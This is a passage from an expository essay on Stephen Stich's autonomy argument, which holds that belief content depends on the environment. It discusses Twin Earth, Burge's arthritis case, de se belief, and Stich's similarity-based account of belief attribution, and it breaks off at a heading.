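# Stephen Stich's argument that belief depends on the environment, and whether it undermines folk psychology

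## Belief, content and the idea of an exact duplicate

The autonomy argument, which Stephen Stich set out in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), concerns whether a science of human behaviour can use the everyday notion of belief. Its first premise is that a psychology that explains behaviour may use only those features of a person that depend on what is inside the person now. Its second premise is that which belief a person has depends partly on other things, such as where the person is, what has happened to them, or what the liquid in the local lakes is made of. Stich concluded that a great many beliefs, as people ordinarily understand them, cannot appear in a scientific explanation of behaviour.

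Stich wrote a little over a decade later that the argument had received a fair amount of attention, very little of it favourable (*Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, reprinted in Stich 2011). Some critics rejected the premise about psychology, and some rejected the premise about belief. Others accepted both and looked for a different notion of belief that science could still use.

### Jones and his lottery ticket

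Stich's working example is a man named Jones, who is watching television and glancing nervously at a lottery ticket in his hand. When the announcer reads out the winning number, Jones jumps up and rushes to the phone. Anyone in the room could explain that Jones believes he has won, believes he must contact the lottery commission promptly to collect, and very much wants to collect.

That explanation is an example of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their mental states, chiefly their beliefs and desires. The term came into wide use only in the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, and add that people are typically disposed to act as if what they believe were true.

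What Jones believes, namely that he has won the lottery, is the *content* of his belief. Content is a loose term, roughly a synonym for "meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains the content of a state as the way that state represents the world as being. Content gives a belief its *truth conditions*, that is, how things would have to be for the belief to be true. Jones's belief is true if he holds a winning ticket in that lottery, and false if he has misread a digit. (He would have run to the phone just as fast in either case, which is a first hint of the trouble to come.)

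### When two people have the same belief

Stich's argument depends on counting beliefs, but the word "belief" is ambiguous in a way that undermines the count. Stich and a reader both believe that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso). In one sense they have the same belief, but in another they have two, since the reader could be persuaded that the capital is Bobo Dioulasso without Stich changing his mind.

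Philosophers mark the difference by separating *types* from *tokens*. The word "banana", for example, contains six letter tokens but only three letter types. A belief token is one person's individual state, which Stich takes to be that person's having a certain property over a period of time. Two tokens are of the same type when they are instances of the same property. The two atlas readers both have the property of *believing that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta*, so their belief tokens are of the same type.

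Stich does not fully explain when two belief tokens belong to different types. He relies on one sufficient condition, that if your belief is true and mine is false, they are not the same belief. The condition is not necessary, since two true beliefs can also be different beliefs. Its sufficiency follows from a traditional account on which believing is a relation between a person and a proposition, and the proposition is what is true or false. One proposition cannot be both true and false, so a true belief and a false one must involve two propositions.

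Several of Stich's early readers disputed this condition, obvious as it looks, and he responded in an appendix. Suppose Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election. It sounds natural to say that they have the same belief, but equally natural to say that they have different ones, since at most one of the beliefs can be true. Stich conceded that ordinary intuition could not support the condition in the way he had assumed. He relied instead on a family of theories that treat belief as a relation between a believer and an abstract object, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way. His conclusion in the appendix is therefore narrower than the one in the body of the paper, because it says only that the conflict arises when beliefs are understood as relations of this kind. This is a real concession, since it allows someone to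 avoid the conflict by holding that Jones and Smith share a belief in the sense of "belief" that matters to psychology.

### The belief-desire thesis

Few people would deny that the story about Jones is true as far as it goes. Stich argues against a more ambitious claim, the *belief-desire thesis*, that scientific laws about beliefs and desires, as ordinarily understood, will explain human action.

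According to the thesis, the word "because" is meant literally in explanations of action. When Jones rushes to the phone because he believes he has won, his belief is among the causes of his rushing. Some philosophers have denied even this and offered non-causal readings of such explanations. The thesis also holds that psychological laws connecting beliefs and desires with actions underlie the causal claim. These laws must concern beliefs and desires as people ordinarily conceive of them. Otherwise one could turn any theory into a theory of belief and desire by relabelling two of its technical terms.

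Stich also assumes, as he thinks nearly every defender of the thesis does, that the laws are about the same properties as the everyday explanation. So if "Jones's belief that he had won was among the causes of his rushing to the phone" is true, some law about a property like *believing that he had just won the lottery* makes it true.

A defender of folk psychology would more likely offer a general law than one about lottery tickets. Mandelbaum and Ballarini give the standard schema: other things being equal, a person who wants an outcome and thinks a certain action would produce it will take that action. But Jones falls under this schema only because of what his desire and belief are about. He has to want to collect the winnings, and his belief has to connect the phone call with *those winnings*. Whether the general law applies to someone still depends on the content of their beliefs, so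 making the law general does not by itself avoid Stich's argument.

Stich's argument does not target Donald Davidson, who held that beliefs and desires cause actions but that the underlying laws are not stated in those terms. Stich mentions this view in a note and calls it idiosyncratic. He had some reason to think that others held the stronger thesis, that there are laws stated in terms of beliefs and desires. In the same note, he cites large bodies of psychological research on problem solving, informal inference and motivation, much of which he reads as a search for such laws.

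Stich came to psychology under the influence of W. V. O. Quine, the American philosopher who doubted that ordinary talk of meaning was fit for science. Stich later described his own view as being that descriptions of people's beliefs are useful but loose, and vary with the context and with who gives them. In the 1970s, cognitive psychology began to flourish, with its picture of the mind as a kind of computer. Jerry Fodor, the leading philosophical interpreter of the new work, took it to be folk psychology made rigorous, a science that posits beliefs and desires and states its generalisations in terms of their content. If Fodor was right, a follower of Quine would have to reject the best psychology available. Stich thought that Fodor had misdescribed the science. A computer manipulates symbols according to their form, whatever they stand for, and Stich held that the psychologists' theories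 worked the same way. The autonomy argument gave him a reason to say that they *should* work that way.

### Supervenience, and how duplicates test for it

To state the premise about psychology exactly, Stich borrows a notion from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Take two families of properties, S and W, and some domain D of things that can have them. Leaving aside a refinement about properties built up out of other properties, the definition is this:

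S *supervenes* on W if and only if, necessarily, any two things in D that share all their W-properties also share all their S-properties.

In symbols, with □ for "necessarily":

□ ∀x, y ∈ D [ ∀P ∈ W (Px ↔ Py) → ∀Q ∈ S (Qx ↔ Qy) ]

If S supervenes on W, there can be no difference in S without a difference in W. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same shape, weight and arrangement of colours as the original, because these properties supervene on the microscopic make-up of the canvas. But El Greco did not paint the copy, and it will sell for much less at auction, so authorship and price do not supervene on what is in the canvas. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point with money. A counterfeit dollar stays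 counterfeit however good it is, because being a dollar depends partly on who printed the note.

Supervenience need not run both ways: mental properties might supervene on brain properties even if two people with rather different brains could have the same thought. Supervenience is also not an explanation, since it only concerns which properties can vary without others varying. That is enough for Stich's purposes. A single pair of things alike in W but unlike in S refutes the claim that S supervenes on W, and the pair only has to be possible, which is why this debate about the methods of psychology uses so many science-fiction examples.

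A *duplicate* of a person is an atom-for-atom copy. It doesn't matter whether someone built the copy or it arose by accident, or whether the two exist at the same time. The duplicate must share every property of the person that supervenes on the person's present internal physical state.

Some things that look psychological plainly fail this test. Suppose a man watched the Watergate hearings on television, and his duplicate came into existence years later. The duplicate seems to remember the hearings and can describe them, but he does not remember them, because he never saw them. Stich accepts this and limits his premise to *explanatory* psychology. His *autonomy principle* restricts the properties that such a psychology may use to those that supervene on a creature's current, internal, physical state. "Current" excludes the creature's history, and "internal" excludes its relations to everything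 around it. The principle leaves open whether remembering is part of the mind. Stich gave little argument for it in 1978 because he thought it obvious. He remarked in a note that he had yet to meet a psychologist who disagreed, but this is only anecdotal evidence.

Belief is the harder case. Suppose that a duplicate of Jones forms by chance on a distant planet at the moment when Jones leaps from his chair. The duplicate also leaps up and looks for a phone, and if asked why, he will say that he has won the lottery. Jones's belief that he has won is true, but the duplicate's is false because he has never entered a lottery. By Stich's condition on sameness of belief, the two men therefore have different beliefs, though they are internally identical and behave in the same way. A critic can reply, as with the rival presidential hopefuls, that there is a good sense in which both men believe the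 same thing. That reply is harder to make in some of Stich's other cases, including one adapted from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like this one except for the chemistry of the stuff its people call "water".

If such cases are what they seem, the content of many beliefs is *wide* (or "broad"), meaning that it depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and can differ between duplicates. *Narrow* content, if there is any, depends only on what is inside the thinker, so duplicates must share it. Externalism is the view that many mental states have wide content. Individualism, or internalism, holds that a person's mental states, or at least the ones that psychology uses, depend only on what is inside the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most people would at first take all content to be narrow. Descartes seems to have done so when he imagined that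 he might have all the same beliefs even if the world were nothing like what he took it to be.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Explanatory psychology may use only properties that a person shares with every possible duplicate.
2. Duplicates can differ in what they believe.
3. Therefore many belief properties cannot figure in explanatory psychology.
4. Therefore the belief-desire thesis loses its main support.
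5. Therefore folk psychology is false, or there are no such things as beliefs.

If the premises are true, so is (3), because (1) excludes any property that duplicates can fail to share. The word "many" matters, because Stich does not claim to have covered every belief. His cases cover beliefs about oneself, one's place and time, other people, and natural kinds such as water. Duplicates might always share a belief about prime numbers, for example.

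The move from (3) to (4) is looser, as Stich acknowledges in his 1978 paper. The argument does not show that there are no laws about beliefs and desires. Stich thinks people expected to find such laws because everyday statements like the one about Jones seem so clearly true, and the belief-desire thesis is a bet that science will vindicate those statements. If science cannot vindicate large numbers of them, the bet looks "idle and unmotivated". A defender may still hope to find, for each belief that duplicates can fail to share, an underlying belief that they must share. Stich calls these underlying beliefs *autonomous*. He admits that he cannot prove the project impossible, and leaves the burden with whoever wants to attempt it.

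The paper does not assert (5). In his later essay, Stich describes his "official" thesis as a claim about what serious scientific psychology should not invoke, and says that it is consistent with there being no beliefs but does not entail it. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, separate the claim that a mature science will not refer to beliefs from the claim that there are none, and observe that explicit arguments from the first to the second are hard to find. According to a review of *Stich and His Critics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs, entered Stich's work with his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science: The Case Against Belief*. He had evidently been thinking in that direction for some time, since the bibliography of the 1978 paper already lists a work called *The Case Against Belief* as in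 preparation.

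## The cases in which duplicates have different beliefs

The claim that duplicates can differ in what they believe rests on thought experiments. The most famous comes from *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam 1973) and was originally about meaning rather than belief. Putnam wanted to refute a theory that combines two assumptions: that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning settles its *extension*, the set of things to which the word applies. He argued that no notion of meaning satisfies both.

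### Water, aluminium and elms

Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like Earth, and its people speak English. The liquid in its lakes looks and behaves like water, and people there call it "water", but it is a compound with a long formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same thing on both planets. After analyzing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

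Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth, and his duplicate, who has the same feelings and the same words running through his head, lives on Twin Earth. Putnam says that Oscar's word "water" nonetheless applied to H2O and his duplicate's to XYZ, just as those words do now, because of how people explain such a word. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", meaning that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Whether another sample is the same liquid depends on its underlying nature, which may take a great deal of scientific work to discover. An Englishman of 1750 who came across some XYZ might well have mistakenly called it water.

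Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head", but he left psychological states there. He thought it absurd to suppose that a duplicate's psychological state differed at all from the original's, and he accepted that the two Oscars have the same beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the point from words to beliefs. Oscar's duplicate has never seen, drunk or heard of water, so when he says "water quenches thirst", he seems to express a belief about XYZ, while Oscar seems to express one about H2O. Stich's argument needs this extension to beliefs, which a reader could resist while accepting everything Putnam says about words.

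The story also has a well-known flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so nobody on a planet without H2O could be an atom-for-atom copy of Oscar. A critic had raised this with Stich by 1978, and in a note to *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* he told anyone troubled by it to construct a similar case using materials not generally found in people.

Putnam had already described a case in which duplicates have different beliefs. Suppose that only an expert can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones. On Twin Earth, molybdenum is the common metal and aluminium the rare one, and people call molybdenum "aluminium" and aluminium "molybdenum". A cook on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth both say "this pan is aluminium", and both are right, but they are talking about different metals. The cooks' bodies need not differ at all.

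The metals case also differs from the 1750 water case because some people can already tell the metals apart. The cook's word "aluminium" applies to whatever the metallurgists around her would count as aluminium, even if she has never met one. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour, and he gives an everyday example. He cannot tell an elm from a beech, and he says his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because other speakers know the difference.

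### Arthritis and the community's usage

If what a person means depends partly on other speakers, then changing those speakers should be enough to change what the person means. Burge (1979) develops a case based on this idea in three steps in *Individualism and the mental*.

The first step describes a patient who is an intelligent and competent speaker of English. He correctly believes that he has had arthritis for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes that the arthritis has now reached his thigh. His doctor tells him that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

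In the second step, the same man lives the same life from birth until he tells the doctor his fear. He has the same diseases and sensations, and he hears and says the same words. The only difference is in his community, where doctors and informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, and dictionaries define the word that way.

The third step is Burge's interpretation of the second. In the imagined community the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man knows no other word that does, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the notion. Burge concludes that the man does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, that he has had arthritis for years, or that his father had it. He has other beliefs, which he expresses with the same sounds, and the one about his thigh may well be true. Burge remarks that the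 man could have died as soon as he voiced his fear, so the doctor's reply does not contribute to the difference in belief.

The chemistry of the disease is the same throughout, so the case does not depend on any theory about the hidden nature of natural kinds. Burge thought that similar cases would work equally well with words for artefacts, colours, social roles or actions, and gave further examples about sofas and contracts. If he is right, wide content is not limited to a few quasi-scientific words.

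### Stich's four pairs

Stich counts two beliefs as different when one is true and the other false. He could not simply reuse the standard examples, because "Water quenches thirst" is true on both planets. Each of the four cases in his 1978 paper therefore pairs a true belief with a false one.

In the first case, Stich believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. Someone then makes a duplicate of him, and a questioner asks each of them whether he has ever tried the wine. Both say "Yes, I have." Stich is right, but his duplicate is wrong, since he has only just come into existence and has never tasted any wine. Their answers differ in truth because their pasts differ. Stich says that the example generalises to almost all beliefs about oneself, which seems a bit hasty. If Stich believes that his heart is beating, his duplicate's corresponding belief is just as true, so the truth-value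 test does not distinguish the two beliefs.

The second case involves one man at two times. Stich imagines being frozen this afternoon, shipped to Iceland, stored for a century or two, and thawed out atom for atom as he was. Before the freezing, he correctly believed that it was the twentieth century and that there were many strawberry farms nearby. When he wakes he still thinks so, but he is now wrong on both counts because the date and place have changed.

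In the third case, Stich imagines a duplicate of himself on a distant planet who also teaches philosophy and has also heard lectures on proper names by a man called "Saul Kripke". As Stich tells it, the Kripke who lectured here was born in Nebraska, while the one who lectured there was born in a state that its inhabitants call "South Dakota". Both Stich and the duplicate say "Saul Kripke was born in Nebraska". Stich's belief is true and the duplicate's is false, and the only relevant difference is where the two Kripkes were born.

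The last case returns to Twin Earth and is set in 1700. An ancestor of Stich's hears from a source he trusts completely that lizards dissolve in water. His duplicate hears the same-sounding story about XYZ. Lizards don't dissolve in water, but some do dissolve in XYZ, so the ancestor's belief is false and his duplicate's is true. Stich says in a note that this case depends on Putnam's being right about the extension of "water", which he accepts but calls controversial.

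Suppose the ancestor tries to dissolve a lizard. The obvious explanation is that he believes lizards dissolve in water. His duplicate does not have that belief but shares with him every property that the autonomy principle allows psychology to use, so the belief cannot be one of those properties.

### What the truth-value premise depends on

To infer differences in belief from these differences in truth value, Stich needs the premise that a true belief and a false one are always of different types. Ordinary judgement is unsettled about whether Jones and Smith, who each expect to win the same election, have the same belief, so he based the premise on theories that relate a believer to an abstract object representing the world. The object might be a proposition, understood as something that is true in some possible worlds and false in others. In an older theory, it is a mental picture that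 depicts the believer's world correctly or incorrectly.

The object of a belief and the world in which the believer lives together determine the belief's truth value. Belief tokens of the same type have the same object, so within a single world they all have the same truth value. If Jones wins, his belief and Smith's differ in truth value, so they must differ in type.

This works only for believers who live in the same possible world, as Stich says. His own pairs do, because his Twin Earth is a faraway planet and not an alternative history. But Burge's patient is in a different position, since his second life is a way that things might have gone. A belief can be true in one possible situation and false in another without becoming a different belief: if K2 had been taller than Everest, the belief that Everest is the highest mountain would simply have been false. Burge accordingly relies on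 something else, namely that the patient's two notions apply to different ranges of ailments. (One could also move the second community to a distant planet, and then Stich's premise would apply directly.)

Anyone who thinks that the object of a belief has no truth value until somebody believes it can also challenge the premise. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence in an inner "language of thought". If Jones and Smith both have the inner sentence "I will win", and that sentence can be true in one head and false in the other, they can share a belief while only one of them is right. Stich saw this possibility and suspected that Fodor would accept it rather than give up the autonomy principle.

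### Sharing a belief about oneself

Two philosophers had by then been working on beliefs like Jones's and Smith's for other reasons. John Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe what he would have put as "I am making a mess". No substitute for "I" explains by itself why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if we assume he also believed he was John Perry.

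Perry concluded that philosophers must distinguish the *belief state* a person is in from *what the person believes* by being in it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, which is why each of them looks in their own cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different person. Perry has his own version of the Iceland case, in which Rip Van Winkle wakes up in the same belief states he fell asleep in twenty years earlier, and so acquires a new set of mostly false beliefs, such as that he is a young man.

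Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, went further, using Perry's character Heimson, a madman who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Hume also believed that he was Hume, and he was right. Suppose that Heimson's head matches Hume's in every way that could matter to what he believes. Lewis thinks that in an important sense the two men then believe the same thing. That thing can't be a proposition, because Heimson and Hume belong to the same world, and a proposition true for one of them is true for the other. Lewis's solution is that the object of a belief is a *property*, which the believer ascribes to himself, and the belief is true if and only if he has that property. Both men ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, and Heimson's belief is false because he lacks it.

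On Lewis's view, Stich and his duplicate both self-ascribe the property of having tasted a 1962 d'Yquem, but only Stich has it. In the second case, the man self-ascribes the property of living in the twentieth century near many strawberry farms, both before and after his stay in the freezer. (Strictly speaking, Lewis would say that a momentary stage of the man does the believing.) In each case the beliefs are of the same type but differ in truth value, so on this view Stich's premise is false.

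Perry's distinction helps the defender of folk psychology less directly, because he agrees with Stich that the two men believe different things. But he thinks common sense already uses shared belief states to explain and predict what people do. A defender could therefore say that the law behind Stich's "Yes, I have" is about the state, not about what he believes by being in it. Stich's paper contains an answer to this. He argues that a state duplicates must share probably has no truth value of its own and represents nothing, and that this is reason enough not to call it a belief. The answer has some force against Perry but less against Lewis, because a self-ascribed property does determine, for each believer, how things must be for that believer to be right.

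Lewis and Stich start from much the same thought but draw opposite conclusions. Lewis holds that we assign objects to beliefs mainly to describe states of the head by their causes and effects. If Heimson and Hume believed different things while their heads matched, the objects could not serve that purpose. Lewis takes this to show that philosophers had chosen the wrong objects. Stich, faced with the same kind of mismatch, doubts that belief has a place in explanatory psychology. In the first two cases, Lewis's response seems better, because it keeps a recognisable notion of belief and loses nothing that the explanations need. Some philosophers, however, deny that beliefs about oneself raise any special problem for the traditional theories, and Ninan points out that they often draw on cases like Heimson's.

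The cases of the two Kripkes and the lizards are different. The belief that Kripke was born in Nebraska, for example, does not appear to be about the believer. Lewis can turn any proposition into the property of living in a world where it is true. But Stich and his duplicate live in the same world, so they either both have such a property or both lack it, and it cannot explain why one of them is right and the other wrong. To find a belief that they share, one has to rewrite the one Stich reported as something like "the man called 'Saul Kripke' whose lectures I heard was born in a state that people here call 'Nebraska'". That is a different belief, since plenty of people might believe that Kripke was born in Nebraska without having heard him lecture.

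In a passage quoted by Slater (1999) in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis himself says that beliefs are in the head but concedes that beliefs *de re*, which are about a particular thing, in general are not. He also says that the meaning of the sentence Putnam uses to express a belief about elms is a poor guide to what Putnam believes. But folk psychology identifies beliefs by means of such sentences. If they are a poor guide to the states that explain behaviour, much of what Stich wanted to show is true.

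Stich anticipates the objection that his cases all involve only *de re* beliefs, while psychology needs only *de dicto* beliefs, which relate a person to a complete proposition and to nothing else. He replies that whether the beliefs are *de re* depends on how one defines the term. According to one test, a report is *de re* if it stays true whenever one replaces a name in it with another term for the same thing. His reports are not *de re* by this test, because he means "Stich believes that Saul Kripke was born in Nebraska" in a sense that could become false if one replaced the name with a description of Kripke that he did not recognise.

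Another way of drawing the line counts a belief as *de re* only if the believer has a real connection with the thing it is about. Suppose Brown believes that the most prosperous rug dealer in Los Angeles is Armenian, only because he thinks all prosperous rug dealers are. His belief is not *de re*, because he has no real connection with the man, as he would if they were close friends. Stich grants that all the beliefs in his examples are *de re* by this standard, and says he designed the cases that way, by keeping the believer the same and cutting the connection. The critic must still find an autonomous belief underlying each of them.

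### Refusing the cases

Other philosophers reject the verdicts about Twin Earth and arthritis altogether. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eddy Zemach complained that pointing at a liquid before modern chemistry could not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam just stipulates that it did. Peter Unger suggested that XYZ might be a kind of water, depending on the details of the story. *Externalism without Essentialism*, a preprint on Putnam's debt to Kripke, argues that Putnam's verdict needs essentialism, roughly the doctrine that a kind has a nature it could not lack. It also argues that scientific classification does not support that doctrine.

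In a later paper, *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) says that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. This makes it harder to use the case to prove that the beliefs are different, since a psychologist might not need the footnote.

Gabriel Segal's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from concepts of kinds that do not exist, such as phlogiston, witches and ghosts. People have reasoned with these concepts and acted on them, though there was never any phlogiston to contribute to the content of the concept of phlogiston. Whether a kind exists makes no difference to how people reason or act, so long as they think it does. Segal infers that even the concept of water, when it explains what somebody does,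 probably has a content that does not depend on the local liquid. Paul Boghossian makes a related point with "Dry Earth", where duplicates of Earth's inhabitants are under the illusion that a clear liquid fills their lakes. He thinks externalists have to say implausible things about what these people believe.

Externalists reply that people can acquire a concept by hearing others theorise, even if it applies to nothing around them. The content of "phlogiston" might then depend on a community of chemists, while the content of "water" also depends on what is in the lakes. This seems a fair reply, because two concepts can play the same role in reasoning without getting their content in the same way. But the more readily externalists allow that people can form concepts of things they have never encountered, the less clear it is why Oscar's duplicate could not have a concept of water. Segal's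 strongest consideration is about what it takes to explain action, so it bears more on what psychology should use than on what Oscar believes.

The dispute about arthritis is over how much somebody has to understand to have a concept. Segal finds it odd to credit the patient, whom philosophers often call Alf, with the concept of arthritis when he doesn't know that arthritis is a disease of the joints. Segal concludes that Alf must have some other concept, which English has no word for and which Alf wrongly associates with the word "arthritis". Kent Bach argues that the strange inferences Alf would draw are evidence that he has some other notion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* (2002), Tim Crane argues that the patient has exactly the same dispositions in both situations and therefore the same concept, which one can call "tharthritis"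 and which covers the thigh. In both communities he believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh, and the only difference is that in the real one he uses the wrong word to say so.

A natural reply to Crane is that the patient behaves like someone who has been wrong about arthritis. When the doctor corrects him in Burge's story, he gives up his view and asks what else might be the matter. If Crane were right, the patient would have been wrong only about a word, and he could have said that he meant the other disease, the one that does occur in thighs. An individualist can say that the patient is merely adopting the doctor's vocabulary, but that does not fit his surprise very well. Partial understanding is also extremely common, and if it were enough to deprive people of a concept, Putnam would have no beliefs about elms.

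Still, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Burge never makes clear how much understanding is enough, and that he accepts that a person who half understands a notion also has some other content that roughly fits his grasp of it. An individualist will then ask why explaining the patient's behaviour should require anything more than this other content.

Brian Loar accepts that the duplicates' beliefs are reported differently, but denies that this settles the matter. Suppose that Jane learns the French word *arthrite* correctly, as a name for a disease of the joints, without realising that it means the same as "arthritis", which she misunderstands as Alf does. She says that she has *arthrite* in her knee and "arthritis" in her thigh. "Jane believes that she has arthritis" now seems to be true of two beliefs that lead her to do different things. If a French doctor cures the first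 ailment, she will keep looking for a cure for the second. The words used to report a belief therefore do not always give the content that explains what the believer does, and Loar concludes that this content may not be wide even where the reports are.

Philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 poll, 51.1 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards externalism, and surveys of other people have also found varying judgements. However, the complaints about empty concepts and half-understood words do not apply to the case of the two Kripkes, because Stich's duplicate understands the name "Saul Kripke" as well as Stich does, and a real man on his planet bears it. An individualist can still insist that the duplicates share a belief, but must then allow that the same belief can be about different men when different people hold it.

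## How people attribute beliefs, on Stich's account

Stich later came to rely less on cases like Twin Earth. In a 1982 paper, "On the Ascription of Content", and at greater length in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, he asked what people are doing when they say that someone believes something. His answer gives a second reason to think that belief depends on the environment, and it doesn't need duplicates. (He remarks in the book that Twin Earth stories exasperate psychologists and leave many other people with no clear intuitions at all.)

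### What a speaker does in saying "S believes that p"

In the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich starts from a view he associates with Fodor. On this view, someone who says "Otto believes that snow is white" is saying that Otto has a sentence in his head with the same content as the one the speaker would express by saying "snow is white". Stich doubts that folk psychology is committed to sentences in the head, but he keeps the idea that speakers describe other people's beliefs in terms of their own.

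To identify which of the speaker's own beliefs is the relevant one, Stich supposes that straightforward assertions typically come about in the same sort of way, with one belief playing the central part, and that the speaker only imagines asserting the sentence in that way. He can't appeal instead to the belief behind the speaker's sincere assertions of the sentence, because a sincere assertion of "p" seems to be just an assertion caused by the belief that p, which would make the explanation circular. Also, probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, yet we understand the claim that somebody believes it.

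Stich also has to explain why belief attributions are usually clear even when the sentences inside them are ambiguous. If Charlie is pacing outside a building and a friend says "He believes his girlfriend has gone to the bank", nobody wonders which woman the friend means or whether "bank" means a riverbank. Stich borrows Davidson's suggestion that the word "that" in "believes that" points to something, as it does in "the boy went like that". The speaker says that Charlie has a belief and then performs a little skit, uttering the words that such a belief would typically produce. The setting removes the ambiguity, just as it would if the speaker were asserting the words in earnest. The idea also draws on Quine, and Stich later called ordinary talk of belief "essentially dramatic".

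Put together, the account is this:

A speaker who says *S believes that p* means that S is in a belief state similar to the one that would play the central causal role if the speaker had just uttered "p" in the typical, straightforward way.

Stich's account relies on similarity, whereas Fodor's requires sameness of content. Stich had looked for a definition of sameness of content and decided that there wasn't one. The more physics a child knows, the stronger the case for saying she believes that E = mc², but there is no natural place to draw the line. Whether people say she believes it also depends on why they are asking. In one example, two quiz-show producers want a question that young Alice can't answer, and one of them rejects Einstein's equation because "she knows that". If the issue were whether Alice could use the equation to solve a problem, people would deny that she believed it.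 Judgements of similarity depend on context in the same way. For example, the Soviet Union was more like Canada in climate but more like Cuba in politics.

### Three ways for beliefs to be alike

Stich thinks people compare beliefs mainly by three kinds of similarity. A case from the preceding chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, involves all three. Suppose Americans call a bitter, curly-leafed salad vegetable "chicory" and a smooth, conical one "endive", and the British use the names the other way round. John, an American who dislikes vegetables and couldn't tell the two apart, has heard that chicory is bitter. When his hostess offers him chicory salad, he says "No thanks, chicory is bitter." Robin, an equally incurious Englishman, has picked up the same sentence from a misinformed compatriot, and he turns down a salad in England with the same words.

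Two states have *causal-pattern similarity* when they interact, or would interact, in similar ways with perception, other mental states and behaviour. John and Robin match in this respect, since each would infer from "this is chicory" that the stuff is bitter, and each refuses the salad. Stich regards this kind of similarity as basic because people compare two states in other ways only if they take them to be at least roughly alike in causal pattern.

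*Ideological similarity* depends on how alike two people's related beliefs are. John and Robin match here too, since neither knows much about chicory. A woman who grew it for a living might also say "chicory is bitter", but she would have hundreds of related beliefs that the two men lack. People can also compare only the beliefs related to one concept. Suppose Boris and Marie both say that abstract art is bourgeois, and they agree about what is bourgeois but not about abstract art. Whether they count as having similar beliefs depends on which topic matters in the conversation.

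*Reference similarity* concerns whether the words two people would use to express their beliefs pick out the same things. John's word picks out the curly vegetable and Robin's the smooth one, though neither man would recognise either vegetable, and nothing in their heads accounts for the difference. Stich leaves open whether the difference comes from the word's causal history, traced back through other speakers to the vegetable itself, or from how the community uses the word, as Burge's arthritis case suggests. Either way, reference similarity makes belief attribution depend on the environment.

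Most of the people Stich asked were strongly inclined to say that John and Robin have different beliefs, and less strongly inclined to say they have the same one. American informants hesitated over how to report Robin's belief in English, but nearly everyone agreed that in Chinese they would use the Chinese word for endive.

Stich can explain why people are drawn to both descriptions of Robin's belief, because on his account the weight given to each kind of similarity depends on the speaker's purposes. Someone explaining why Robin refused the salad is interested in causal pattern, and may say that Robin thinks chicory is bitter, just as John does. Someone who wants to correct Robin's mistake needs to know which vegetable he is wrong about, and will say that he believes endive is bitter. That would be an odd thing to say on a quiz show, where the exact words matter, because Robin would never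 answer "endive".

The account also explains the unsettled judgement about Jones and Smith, who each expect to win the election. Their beliefs are alike in causal pattern but differ in reference. Beliefs about oneself require an extra rule. If a bear attacks a man, he believes that a bear is attacking him, and he curls up. The belief an onlooker would express with "a bear is attacking him" makes the onlooker run for help, so the two beliefs differ greatly in causal pattern. Stich has to add that, with words like "him", we compare the man's belief with the one the speaker would express by saying "me". This addition looks ad hoc, though fairly natural.

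Even when speakers judge a belief by its causal pattern, they may care about one part of that pattern and not another. Peter is colour-blind and doesn't know it. When he puts a green Christmas ball in the box for red ones, a fellow shop worker tells him that he can't really believe the ball is red. In another story, he is a night watchman with orders to pull the red lever if the alarm rings. It rings, he pulls a green lever, and the natural explanation is that he believed the lever was red. People describe his belief differently in the two stories because the first is about his eyesight and the second is about his reasoning.

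### Mrs T.

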